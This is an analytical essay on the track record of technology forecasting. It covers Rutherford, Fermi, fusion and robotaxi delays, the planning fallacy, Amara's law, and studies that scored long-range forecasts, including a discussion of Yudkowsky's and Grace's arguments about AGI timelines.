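On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good evidence from his own laboratory, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had fired protons at lithium the year before. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the nucleus broke in two and released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV). The proton needed only about 0.25 MeV, so each hit released nearly seventy times the proton's energy.

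But at that energy only about one proton in a billion hit a nucleus and split it. Firing a billion protons took 250 million MeV and released 17 MeV, less than a ten-millionth of the energy used. Rutherford was right that this was a hopeless way to generate power, and it remains so today.

Rutherford mistakenly judged the goal by the one method he knew. James Chadwick, also in Rutherford's laboratory, had discovered the neutron in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them as they repel protons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about Rutherford's speech in *The Times*. By the usual account, he was crossing a street the next day when he realised that an element which released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could keep a reaction going without a beam. The exact day is uncertain because the story comes from Szilard's later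 recollections.

Such a reaction can grow very quickly. If each nucleus that splits causes two more to split, about 10²⁴ nuclei are splitting after 80 steps, as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. In 1934 Szilard applied for patents that described the chain reaction and the critical size above which it would cause an explosion. He came close to predicting both the atomic bomb and the reactor, though Clarke writes that no scientist could have predicted either.

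But he didn't know which element would work, and he spent years on wrong candidates such as beryllium and indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping one of his patents secret, that the patent no longer needed to be maintained. That week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing the paper that led to the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons. A month later Szilard asked the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

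Some historians doubt that Rutherford's remark was his real opinion. In *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011), John Jenkin points out that Rutherford privately told Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence and that someone should keep an eye on it. In 1916 Rutherford had also said he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people lived in peace.

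This shows that he thought atomic power might be possible, but not that he was trying to mislead anyone in 1933. He gave much the same assessment in *The Newer Alchemy* (1937), calling the outlook unpromising but adding that neutrons would open new possibilities if someone found a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. He is unlikely to have published that if he wanted to keep people away from the idea. He may well have wanted to discourage journalists, since Clarke says he often made fun of sensational predictions about atomic energy. Most likely, he meant what he said about the known methods but put it too strongly.

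### Fermi's ten per cent

After news of fission reached America in January 1939, the main question was whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard wanted physicists to prepare for the possibility that it did. He asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to talk to Enrico Fermi, who had just joined Columbia and knew as much about neutrons as anyone in the world. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Szilard's recollections.

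Fermi told Rabi and Szilard there was only a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. When Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

By March, experiments at Columbia suggested that each fission released about two neutrons. On 2 December 1942, a team under Fermi produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago. Fermi's 10% estimate would get a poor Brier score of 0.81, but events with a 10% chance do happen, and he changed his mind as soon as he had measurements. He never called the reaction impossible. Rabi objected to treating a 10% chance of something so dangerous as negligible.

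By Szilard's account, Fermi thought it was cautious to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was cautious to assume the worst and take precautions. Scientists who take Fermi's approach protect their reputations, because colleagues are more likely to laugh at a false alarm than at excessive doubt. Chanute saw something similar among engineers, who he said had avoided flight until recently because of the "odium" attached to studying it. When serious people avoid a field, their absence is part of the reason it looks hopeless.

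Secrecy misled outsiders further. The Wrights flew for more than half an hour in October 1905, then stopped flying for over two years while they looked for buyers, and refused to show their machine. In *Wilbur Wright*, one visitor to Wilbur's demonstrations at Le Mans in August 1908 admits that he and others had doubted the brothers until then. In 1940 American physicists began to withhold their papers on fission. Anyone who relied on the journals would have thought that progress had stopped, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had suddenly stopped appearing and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

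### The denials that nobody quotes

People who collect foolish predictions choose them because they failed, so these collections can't show how often experts are wrong. Suppose experts call 1,000 machines impossible and engineers later build 20 of them. The experts were wrong 2% of the time. If they had rejected only 25 machines, they would have been wrong 80% of the time, but the collection could contain the same 20 quotations. Clarke claimed in his First Law that such denials are very probably wrong, but to support that he would need to count the correct ones too.

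Experts have also been right many times when they called something impossible, but collections of famous mistakes leave those cases out. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines, and nobody has built one since. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Many physicists said it couldn't be true, other laboratories failed to reproduce it reliably, and a review for the US Department of Energy that year found no convincing evidence.

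Newcomb also correctly rejected some ideas. He warned inventors against trying to build a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin shell, because no known material could withstand the pressure. Nobody has flown such a balloon yet. He also ridiculed a Congress-funded project to make rain in Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky.

The quotations are often unreliable. Today in Science History could find no source for the popular line in which Newcomb calls flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". Within a few years of Newcomb's article, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* used his sentence about the demonstration as an example of expert error, but changed "seems to the writer" to the firmer "I consider". The list in Business Jet Traveler begins with Lord Kelvin calling heavier-than-air flying machines impossible in 1895, but nobody seems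 to have found this in his writings. In an 1896 letter, he did write that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any flight except ballooning.

People can often judge in advance whether a denial is correct by looking at the reasons for it. Perpetual motion would violate a physical law, the conservation of energy, whereas Newcomb and Rutherford objected to particular methods and then extended those objections to all the others. This check isn't perfect, because Newcomb's objection to the vacuum balloon still holds even though it also depends on the materials he knew, and a stronger material might someday prove him wrong.

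People who believe a machine is possible can still be wrong about when it will be built. In a talk around 1970, Clarke said that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001. His First Law doesn't cover this mistake, because it concerns only whether something is possible.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Yudkowsky uses Wright and Fermi to make an argument about AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to people not wanting to look foolish by panicking alone. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, because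 everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

Yudkowsky argues that nothing will play this role for AGI. There may be signs that it is close, but respected people will always be able to dispute them. Experts' own sense of how far away it is won't help either, since Wright and Fermi thought success was remote or unlikely shortly before they achieved it. He argues that a problem can feel equally far off to researchers until they are very close to solving it, though he doesn't claim that a technology usually arrives soon after experts say it is fifty years away. He thinks that when researchers say AGI is decades away, it is mostly because they don't know how to build it, current systems take great effort to get working, and those systems still make stupid mistakes. All of this could be true a few years before someone succeeds.

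He also describes asking a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said that no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The forecast held, but a system reached 90% late in 2019, within about a year after the deadline.

Yudkowsky's historical evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. Fermi gave a 10% chance that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. Yudkowsky describes this as 90% confidence that it was impossible, which makes it sound close to a denial. In both of his cases, the airplane and the chain reaction, an outsider could also have seen signs beforehand. Langley had flown a large unmanned model for more than half a mile in 1896, and the Wrights made hundreds of controlled glides in 1902. Scientists announced fission publicly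 in January 1939, and within months journals published measurements of the neutrons it released. The cases support his claim that experts can disagree about the signs until very late, but they don't show that a breakthrough comes without signs.

A handful of famous cases can't show how much weight to give experts who call a technology distant. That depends on how often experts say this when the technology is distant and how often they say it when it is near. Suppose they say it 95% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, and someone starts with a 10% chance that the technology is near. After hearing experts call it distant, she should lower that chance to (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 7%. These percentages are invented, and the famous cases are too few to provide real ones. But unless experts almost never recognise that a technology is near, their doubts should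 count for something.

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She thinks the fire alarm is the wrong model for how people come to take a danger seriously. People often act on risks without any one decisive signal, as evidence builds up and more of them speak openly about the danger. She would rather look for ways to make concern less embarrassing than worry about the lack of an alarm.

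Later events partly support Grace. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, together with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Voicing such a concern was much less embarrassing by then, although researchers still disagreed about how close AGI was. But Grace's reply doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's worry about timing, because concern could grow gradually and still grow too slowly.

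## Why do promised technologies arrive late or never?

People who promise machines too early often know the subject as well as the doubters do. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones, as happens in the Sun. Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, a Romanian account of a *Financial Times* article, reports that as of 2026 no fusion experiment had produced more electricity than it consumed.

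Driverless taxis also missed their promised dates, but they now carry passengers in many American cities. Supersonic airliners carried passengers for 27 years and then went out of service.

### Fusion and its budgets

The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (July 1976) set out how to reach a demonstration fusion power station under five levels of funding, with a separate date for each.

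| Funding level | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Level of effort | possibly never | not given |
| Moderately expanding | early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | late 1990s | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Their main case was the aggressive programme, with a plant in 1998. They also assumed that the physics experiments would go reasonably well.

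Congress never provided the money that the 1976 estimates called for. By 1990 the United States had spent about $11 billion on fusion, in 1990 dollars, while those estimates implied about $36 billion by the time a plant ran. Planners then moved the plant's date to about 2020, again on condition that budgets rose. But for 1996 Congress gave fusion 40% less than the Department of Energy had requested and told the programme to expect level budgets at best, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*.

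The 1998 date was therefore a conditional forecast. Its condition was not met, so the forecast went untested and counts as neither a miss nor a success.

ITER, a test reactor that 35 countries are building in southern France, is the best evidence on whether money would have been enough. Its members have paid far more than they first planned, and it is still very late. Its managers first aimed to start experiments in the mid-2010s and later moved the date to 2025. *Fusion nucléaire : les startups privées sont-elles en train de doubler ITER ?*, published by Techniques de l'Ingénieur, reports that in July 2024 they moved the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, to at least 2033. The date is now 2034, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*. One cause of the delay was tiny cracks in cooling pipes. The managers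 decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe, and workers had to lift a section of the reactor back out of its pit.

Work has since gone faster. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of the reactor chamber's nine sections almost six months ahead of schedule. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that European manufacturers finished their last section in October. Even so, ITER will not generate electricity. ITER's record doesn't prove that a well-funded American programme would have failed in the 1990s, since dividing the manufacturing among so many countries also causes delays, but it does make it hard to blame budgets alone.

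In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California became the first site to achieve fusion ignition, as POWER Magazine's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy* reports. Its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules to a pellet of fuel, which released about 3. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so the reaction released about 1% of the energy the machine used. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, hopes to be next to get more energy out of the fuel than goes into it. In 2021 it said that its SPARC machine would run by 2025, but the company now plans to switch SPARC on in 2027, according to UA.News' *CFS to receive $85 million for fusion energy chips*.

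### From a good demonstration to a driverless taxi

In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless-car project, said his elder son would reach driving age in four and a half years, and his team wanted to make sure the boy wouldn't need a licence. In December of that year Elon Musk said Tesla was about two years from full autonomy. In 2016 Ford announced plans for a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021. In April 2019 Musk said there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020.

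Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022 without launching a car. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024, a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in 2025. Google's project, now the company Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Urmson's prediction was therefore about a year too early if one service in one city counts, but most American teenagers still need a licence.

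Waymo also missed a forecast about scale. In 2018 it announced a deal for up to 20,000 Jaguars, which it said could make a million trips a day. In March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, the company reported 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, with around 3,000 cars. Uber makes 500,000 passenger trips in about half an hour. But Waymo's weekly rides had grown tenfold in under two years, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counts 14 cities by September. Sceptics were also wrong when an October 2022 *Bloomberg Businessweek* headline said that self-driving cars were "going nowhere" after $100 billion of investment.

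Good demonstrations were one reason for the early optimism. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself 98.2% of the way, while they worked the pedals. The service in Phoenix came 25 years later.

Suppose a system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance that it completes 100 steps is

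0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A machine that gets each step right 90% of the time would almost never finish. At 99% per step it would finish about 37% of the time, at 99.9% about 90%, and at 99.99% about 99%. To get from 37% to 99%, engineers have to remove 99 of every 100 remaining mistakes. A company can film a successful run before they do, but its customers would also get the failures, about 63 in every 100 runs.

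This underestimates machines that can recover from their mistakes. When a Waymo car meets a situation it can't handle, it can stop and request guidance from a person at the company, so it doesn't have to handle every street on its own. Cars still get stuck, though, and according to Liberal.gr, San Francisco has complained that police officers or firefighters sometimes have to deal with them.

Proving that a machine is dependable also takes time. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made this calculation for self-driving cars in 2016, when American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. They found that test cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers.

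A dependable service also has to pay for itself. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but also that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles.

### Supersonic airliners worked and did not spread

In 1962 the British and French governments agreed to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde. It first flew in 1969 and began carrying paying passengers in 1976. Flights between London and New York took about three and a half hours. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes. Boeing's engineers expected supersonic aircraft to take over passenger travel, and they raised the 747's cockpit partly so that airlines could load freight through its nose. But only British Airways and Air France bought Concordes. They flew 14 between them and retired the last in 2003.

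Forecasters who expected supersonic travel to become normal were right about the engineering but misjudged the costs and how much noise the public would tolerate. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a 747, and the price of oil rose sharply in 1973. That year American regulators also banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise.

The flying car had a similar fate on a much smaller scale. Moulton Taylor, an American engineer, flew his Aerocar in 1949, and the US government certified it as airworthy in 1956. A manufacturer offered to mass-produce it if he could find 500 buyers. He found about 250, and only six Aerocars were built.

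Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who had read many old technology predictions, gives his impressions of them in *Futurism’s Track Record*. He thinks futurists have been fairly good at saying what would be feasible but often too early with their dates, and poor at telling which working prototypes would make commercial sense. He calls this an impression and not a systematic survey. (Studies that have counted early and late errors come in the next section.)

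As of late 2026, nobody sells tickets for supersonic flights, but such flights may return. Boom Supersonic, an American company that once planned to carry passengers by 2023, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025.

### Why plans slip

The "planning fallacy", named by Kahneman and Tversky, is people's habit of expecting their own project to go close to the best case, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In a 1994 study, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Even when asked how long they would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of about 49 days. The students had no investors to impress, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation for late projects.

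A machine with many new parts makes the problem worse. If a project needs ten parts, and each independently has an 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten are ready is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

If a project needs ten parts, and each independently has an 80% chance of being ready on time, the project has an 89% chance of being late, even if every team estimates its own odds correctly. For the project to have an even chance of being on time, each part would need about a 93% chance. ERDA's planners listed 21 elements that a demonstration fusion plant required, from superconducting magnets to the handling of radioactive fuel. At 80% each, the chance of having all of them on time would have been below 1%.

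The parts of a real project are not independent. If a single budget cut tends to delay many of them together, they also tend to be on time together, so the chance that all ten are ready by the deadline is between 11% and 80%. This is only the chance of finishing on time, and a project that misses its deadline can still wait for the late parts to arrive.

The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects, from railways to Olympic Games. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that 8.5% of them met both their budget and their schedule, and that only 0.5% also delivered the expected benefits. Nuclear power stations cost 120% more than planned on average, but solar farms only 1% more. Flyvbjerg attributes the difference to practice, because a solar farm's builders install thousands of identical panels, while a nuclear station is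 close to a one-off. Other researchers, including Peter Love, argue that such figures exaggerate the errors by comparing final costs with early estimates for projects that later changed.

Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference-class forecasting, is a procedure for taking the outside view. The planner finds out how far each project in the reference class overran, then adds enough to the new estimate to reduce the risk of an overrun to an acceptable level. Britain's transport ministry adopted this method in 2004. For a railway, it advised adding 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. That year, consultants tried the method on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The estimate was £256 million before any allowance for risk, so an 80% chance of staying within budget required about £400 million. The city later changed the route, and the line it opened in 2014 cost £776 million.

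The method has a bigger weakness when nobody has yet made the technology work. The railway projects in Flyvbjerg's reference class all used technology that already worked. A forecaster who used their overruns to correct a fusion company's schedule would ignore the chance that the reactor never works.

### What a promise earns

Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts affect the people who hear them. Harro van Lente, who helped found the field in the 1990s, describes a cycle in which researchers promise that a technology will solve an important problem. Funders accept the promise and pay for the work, and rivals join in to avoid being left behind. The promise then becomes a requirement, because everyone expects the researchers to meet their own targets. If they then admit that a date was too early, they could lose their funding.

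The American fusion company Helion Energy has weakened two of its predictions. It first expected its Polaris prototype to produce net electricity, meaning more than it consumes, as soon as 2024 (Neuhauser, 2026, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*). It now refers only to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires no surplus. Helion had also predicted that its first power plant would produce electricity for Microsoft by 2028. It now says on its website that the plant will "begin initial operations" that year, without explaining what those are, and an executive has ruled out full power in 2028. Two physicists published papers in 2026 that question whether the design can work, but Helion disputes their conclusions.

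Neuhauser thinks the early dates helped Helion raise $1.5 billion. *Helion получила $175 млн на полупроводники* (2026), a Russian report on a federal grant to the company, puts the total above $3.2 billion. Investors have kept funding Helion even though its dates are now less firm. A week after Neuhauser's article, the company added money to its latest funding round, bringing it to $500 million, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026).

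It's hard to tell how much Helion's early dates mattered to investors. Nearly all of its rivals aim for the 2030s or later, and some have raised as much money. Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised another $1 billion in July 2026 (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). Investors are funding the whole field. Private fusion companies raised just over $1 billion from 2016 to 2020 (Jacobs, *After 70 years of false starts, fusion energy is finally gaining momentum*) and $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026 alone, according to Antena 3.

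The dates that the public hears can be too early even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose ten equally able companies each honestly estimate when their reactor will work, and some guess too early and others too late. If investors and journalists favour the earliest dates, people will mostly hear about the companies that guessed too early. The same could happen with AI companies.

Pessimists can have a stake in their forecasts too. Antena 3 quotes ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, as saying that a fusion plant will "never" be connected to the grid within five to ten years. He may well be right, but he works for a public project that looks slow next to the companies' promises.

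### Amara's law

People who have watched several such cycles often quote Amara's law, which says that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978 and gives a version from 1965, which the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider was already calling a "modern maxim".

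Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) offers two reasons for the pattern. Excited people overlook the dull obstacles that slow a technology at first, and they forget that its effects compound. Compounding could make a forecast too high at first and too low later. Suppose a forecaster expects the use of a technology to grow by 10 units a year, but it reaches 2 units in the first year and doubles every year after that. After five years she expects 50 units and there are 32. After six she expects 60 and there are 64, and after eight she expects 80 and there are 256.

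But this only shows that the pattern can happen. Many technologies never start doubling. In the 1960s people overestimated Concorde's effect in both the short and the long run, and Bhabha's forecast has been too optimistic for half a century. Defenders of the law can always say the long run hasn't arrived yet, since Amara didn't say how long it is. Hindsight also makes the law look better, because people tend to quote it about successes like the Internet and not about failures like airships.

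A fair test of Amara's law would use technologies listed before anyone knew which would succeed, and compare numerical forecasts of their use after, say, five and twenty years with what happened. No such test seems to be well known. According to t2informatik, a German business site, there is no scientific evidence that people in general overestimate short-term effects. Think Insights' *Amara's Law* makes the point more cautiously and suggests that the error may be confined to hyped technologies and driven by people with a stake in them. Neither site is a research outlet, so a proper test may exist that neither mentions.

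*How often do economic forecasters get it right?* (Morikawa, 2020) describes studies of government forecasts of economic growth up to three years ahead, in which optimism tended to increase with the horizon. Amara's law would suggest the opposite. These studies don't refute the law, since growth is not a technology and three years is hardly the long run, but they make it risky to assume that forecasts become too cautious as they reach further ahead.

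## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Famous predictions are a biased sample, so a fairer test is to score every item on an old list of forecasts. A few researchers have done this for forecasts that looked ten years or more ahead, and found success rates from 14% to 89%. Much of that range comes from differences in scoring, so the rates are hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a success.

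### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the future, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half had arrived on time. In computers and communication about 80% had, but in every other field the figure was below about 50%.

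Albright had eight experts rate each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant that it hadn't happened yet but might. He counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of items passed. This test is fairly strict. An item that got a 2 from six experts and a 3 from the other two would have averaged 2.25 and failed, even though three quarters of the panel thought it had come true.

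The panel's favourites included cheap worldwide communication and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. Near the bottom were human hibernation lasting months and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright's explanation is that computing and communications equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters only had to expect this to continue. (The next section looks at how reliable such trends are.)

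Some of the computing items may also have been easy to predict. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the four best-rated forecasts, but large companies had been running payroll on computers since the 1950s. Nobody asked a comparison group in 1967 how likely each item seemed, so there is no way to tell how much credit Kahn and Wiener deserve for this forecast.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, accepted Albright's scoring and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, at even odds give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between 1/6 and 5/6. So they should have given each of the 100 main items more than 5/6, or 83%. If they gave each one 90% and 45 came true,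 their Brier score was

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

The forecasters would have had a Brier score of 0.25 if they had given every forecast a 50% probability. Muehlhauser acknowledges that their intentions are hard to determine, since the book also denies trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. He still thinks they were most likely hugely overconfident.

### The 30% rule

Albright's panel judged whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) also tested whether forecasters got the date right. It counted a forecast as a success only if the event came no earlier or later than the predicted year by more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made ten years ahead could therefore be off by up to three years.

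Suppose one engineer predicted in 1960 that a machine would first work in 1990, another predicted the same date in 1980, and the machine first worked in 1994. Both were wrong by four years, but the rule counts only the 1960 forecast as a success. It allows that forecast an error of nine years either way because it looked thirty years ahead, and allows the 1980 forecast only three years because it looked ten years ahead.

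There is something to be said for this, because the engineer in 1960 knew less and had a harder job. But a wider window is also easier to hit by luck. Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, worked out how much easier when she used the rule again for a larger study. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, so that

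chance of a lucky hit = (1 + 0.6 × years ahead) / 59

This gives a ten-year forecast a 12% chance of succeeding by luck, a twenty-year forecast 22% and a thirty-year forecast 32%. The number 59 is rather arbitrary, since Mullins added the longest forecast in her data to the largest error she kept. But whatever number replaces it, a thirty-year forecast is still about 2.7 times as likely to succeed by luck as a ten-year one.

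The rule can also count a forecast as a success when it gave the wrong number for its target year. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual level in 2000 was about 370, so the forecast overstated the rise since 1972 by roughly a quarter. But the level reached 380 around 2005, and the rule allows a 28-year forecast to miss by 8.4 years, so the forecast counts as a success. Whether that's fair depends on whether the forecaster was predicting a quantity or a date. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that commissioned Mullins' study, criticised the study for treating every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen.

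### Does accuracy fall with distance?

In Fye's study, about 38 to 39% of the forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those that looked further did. The 30% rule allows larger errors for more distant dates, so accuracy probably fell more steeply than these figures suggest.

Mullins found that the success rate did not decline for longer-range forecasts. Her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome. Of these, 761 were clear enough to assess, and the team established what had happened for 435. She dropped 12 because their dates were off by more than 23 years, which left 423 for the statistics. The success rate was 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 37% for more than 20 years.

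These results conflict less than they seem to. Fye's team found the drop between forecasts of up to ten years and longer ones, but Mullins had no forecasts shorter than ten years and only 47 of exactly ten. Most of her sample, 252 of the 423, looked more than 20 years ahead. Fye's team excluded such forecasts as outliers, and the 30% rule is loosest for them. By Mullins' model of luck, a success rate of about a third is nearly three times what guessing would achieve for ten-year forecasts, but hardly better than guessing for thirty-year ones.

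Mullins also included forecasts about population, energy, farming and the economy, so only 128 of her 435 checked forecasts were about technology. Population is easier to predict twenty years ahead than most machines are, because most of the people who will be adults then have already been born. We can't tell from her published totals how much this affected her results, because she doesn't break down the technology forecasts by time span.

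The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of political forecasts with stated probabilities, but very few of his ten-year questions had come due when he published his first results in 2005, so those results provide little evidence about forecasts that long. People often cite his finding that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out, but when Muehlhauser checked the figures, he found a smaller fall than he had expected.

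### Experts against trends

Fye's team found that forecasts from quantitative methods, such as fitting a curve to past data, were the most accurate about dates, but forecasts from experts were the most likely to describe something that eventually happened. This fits Muehlhauser's impression that futurists judge feasibility better than timing.

Mullins' data confirm half of this and contradict the other half. The table covers the five methods for which she had a reasonable number of forecasts. The last column is her count of events that had happened divided by the number of forecasts.

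| Method | Forecasts | Right under the 30% rule | Happened at any date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% |

Expert opinion ranked last at predicting both when something would happen and whether it would happen at all. The last column therefore doesn't support the idea that experts are best at judging whether something will happen.

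But this is weak evidence against experts in general, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single document, a Delphi study that RAND published in 1964. It contained some very vague questions, and many of its dates were far off. The forecasts from qualitative trends also came from one document, by NASA. Accuracy also varied widely between documents that used the same method. Of the reports based on quantitative trends, NASA's *Outlook for Space* was right 68% of the time and a UN forecast of world agriculture 20%.

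Mullins' tests suggest that if experts and quantitative trends were equally accurate, a gap this large would appear about once in 10,000 tries. That calculation treats every forecast as independent, but the RAND report's forecasters shared assumptions, so a mistake in one forecast probably came with mistakes in others. The evidence is therefore closer to a comparison of four reports than of 136 forecasts.

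She also claims that every method did better than an uninformed guess, which her model put at 21% on average, but expert opinion scored 17%. Her test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, so its failure to show this for experts is not evidence that they were better.

### Too early or too late?

Both studies report that forecasters were as likely to predict events too early as too late. This doesn't show that forecasters have no bias toward early dates, which would be surprising given that forecasts for fusion and robotaxis were too early.

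Mullins could only measure an error in years if the event had happened, which was true of 236 of the 423 forecasts. Some of the 187 she left out predicted that an existing situation would continue, and she didn't look for another date for these. Many of the rest predicted something that still hadn't happened when her team checked, years after the deadline. If a forecaster in 1964 predicted a machine by 1990 and nobody has built it yet, his date was too early, but the average doesn't include his error.

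Some of the pessimistic errors are doubtful too. The RAND panel predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the American army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. This counts as an error of 42 years, but Mullins' researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the panel. Leaving out the 12 largest errors helps with extreme cases like this one, but not with smaller doubtful errors.

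So the finding applies to technologies that did arrive. If we include forecasts of technologies that never arrived, forecasters were almost certainly too optimistic more often than too pessimistic.

These studies contain almost no examples of the opposite error, wrongly calling something impossible. Mullins notes that none of the forecasts in her study said an event would not happen by some date. Scoring lists of predicted inventions will reveal errors like Kahn's but not mistaken claims of impossibility like Newcomb's.

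### Military technology in 2020

The highest scores come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller. Ten senior Army scientists assessed the forecasts, with four to ten of them scoring each one. A forecast scored 1, meaning entirely true, if anyone in the world had put the technology through its final tests, offered it for sale or used it in the field, even experimentally. The assessors could give partial scores but mostly gave 0 or 1. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the final score, usually the most common one.

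The forecasts' average mark was 0.76. If a mark of at least 0.5 counts as correct, 81% of the forecasts were correct. The figure is 89% if it's enough that researchers were still making progress in the direction the forecast had pointed to. Kott and Perconti's 2025 summary for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, gives the accuracy as "76% or better".

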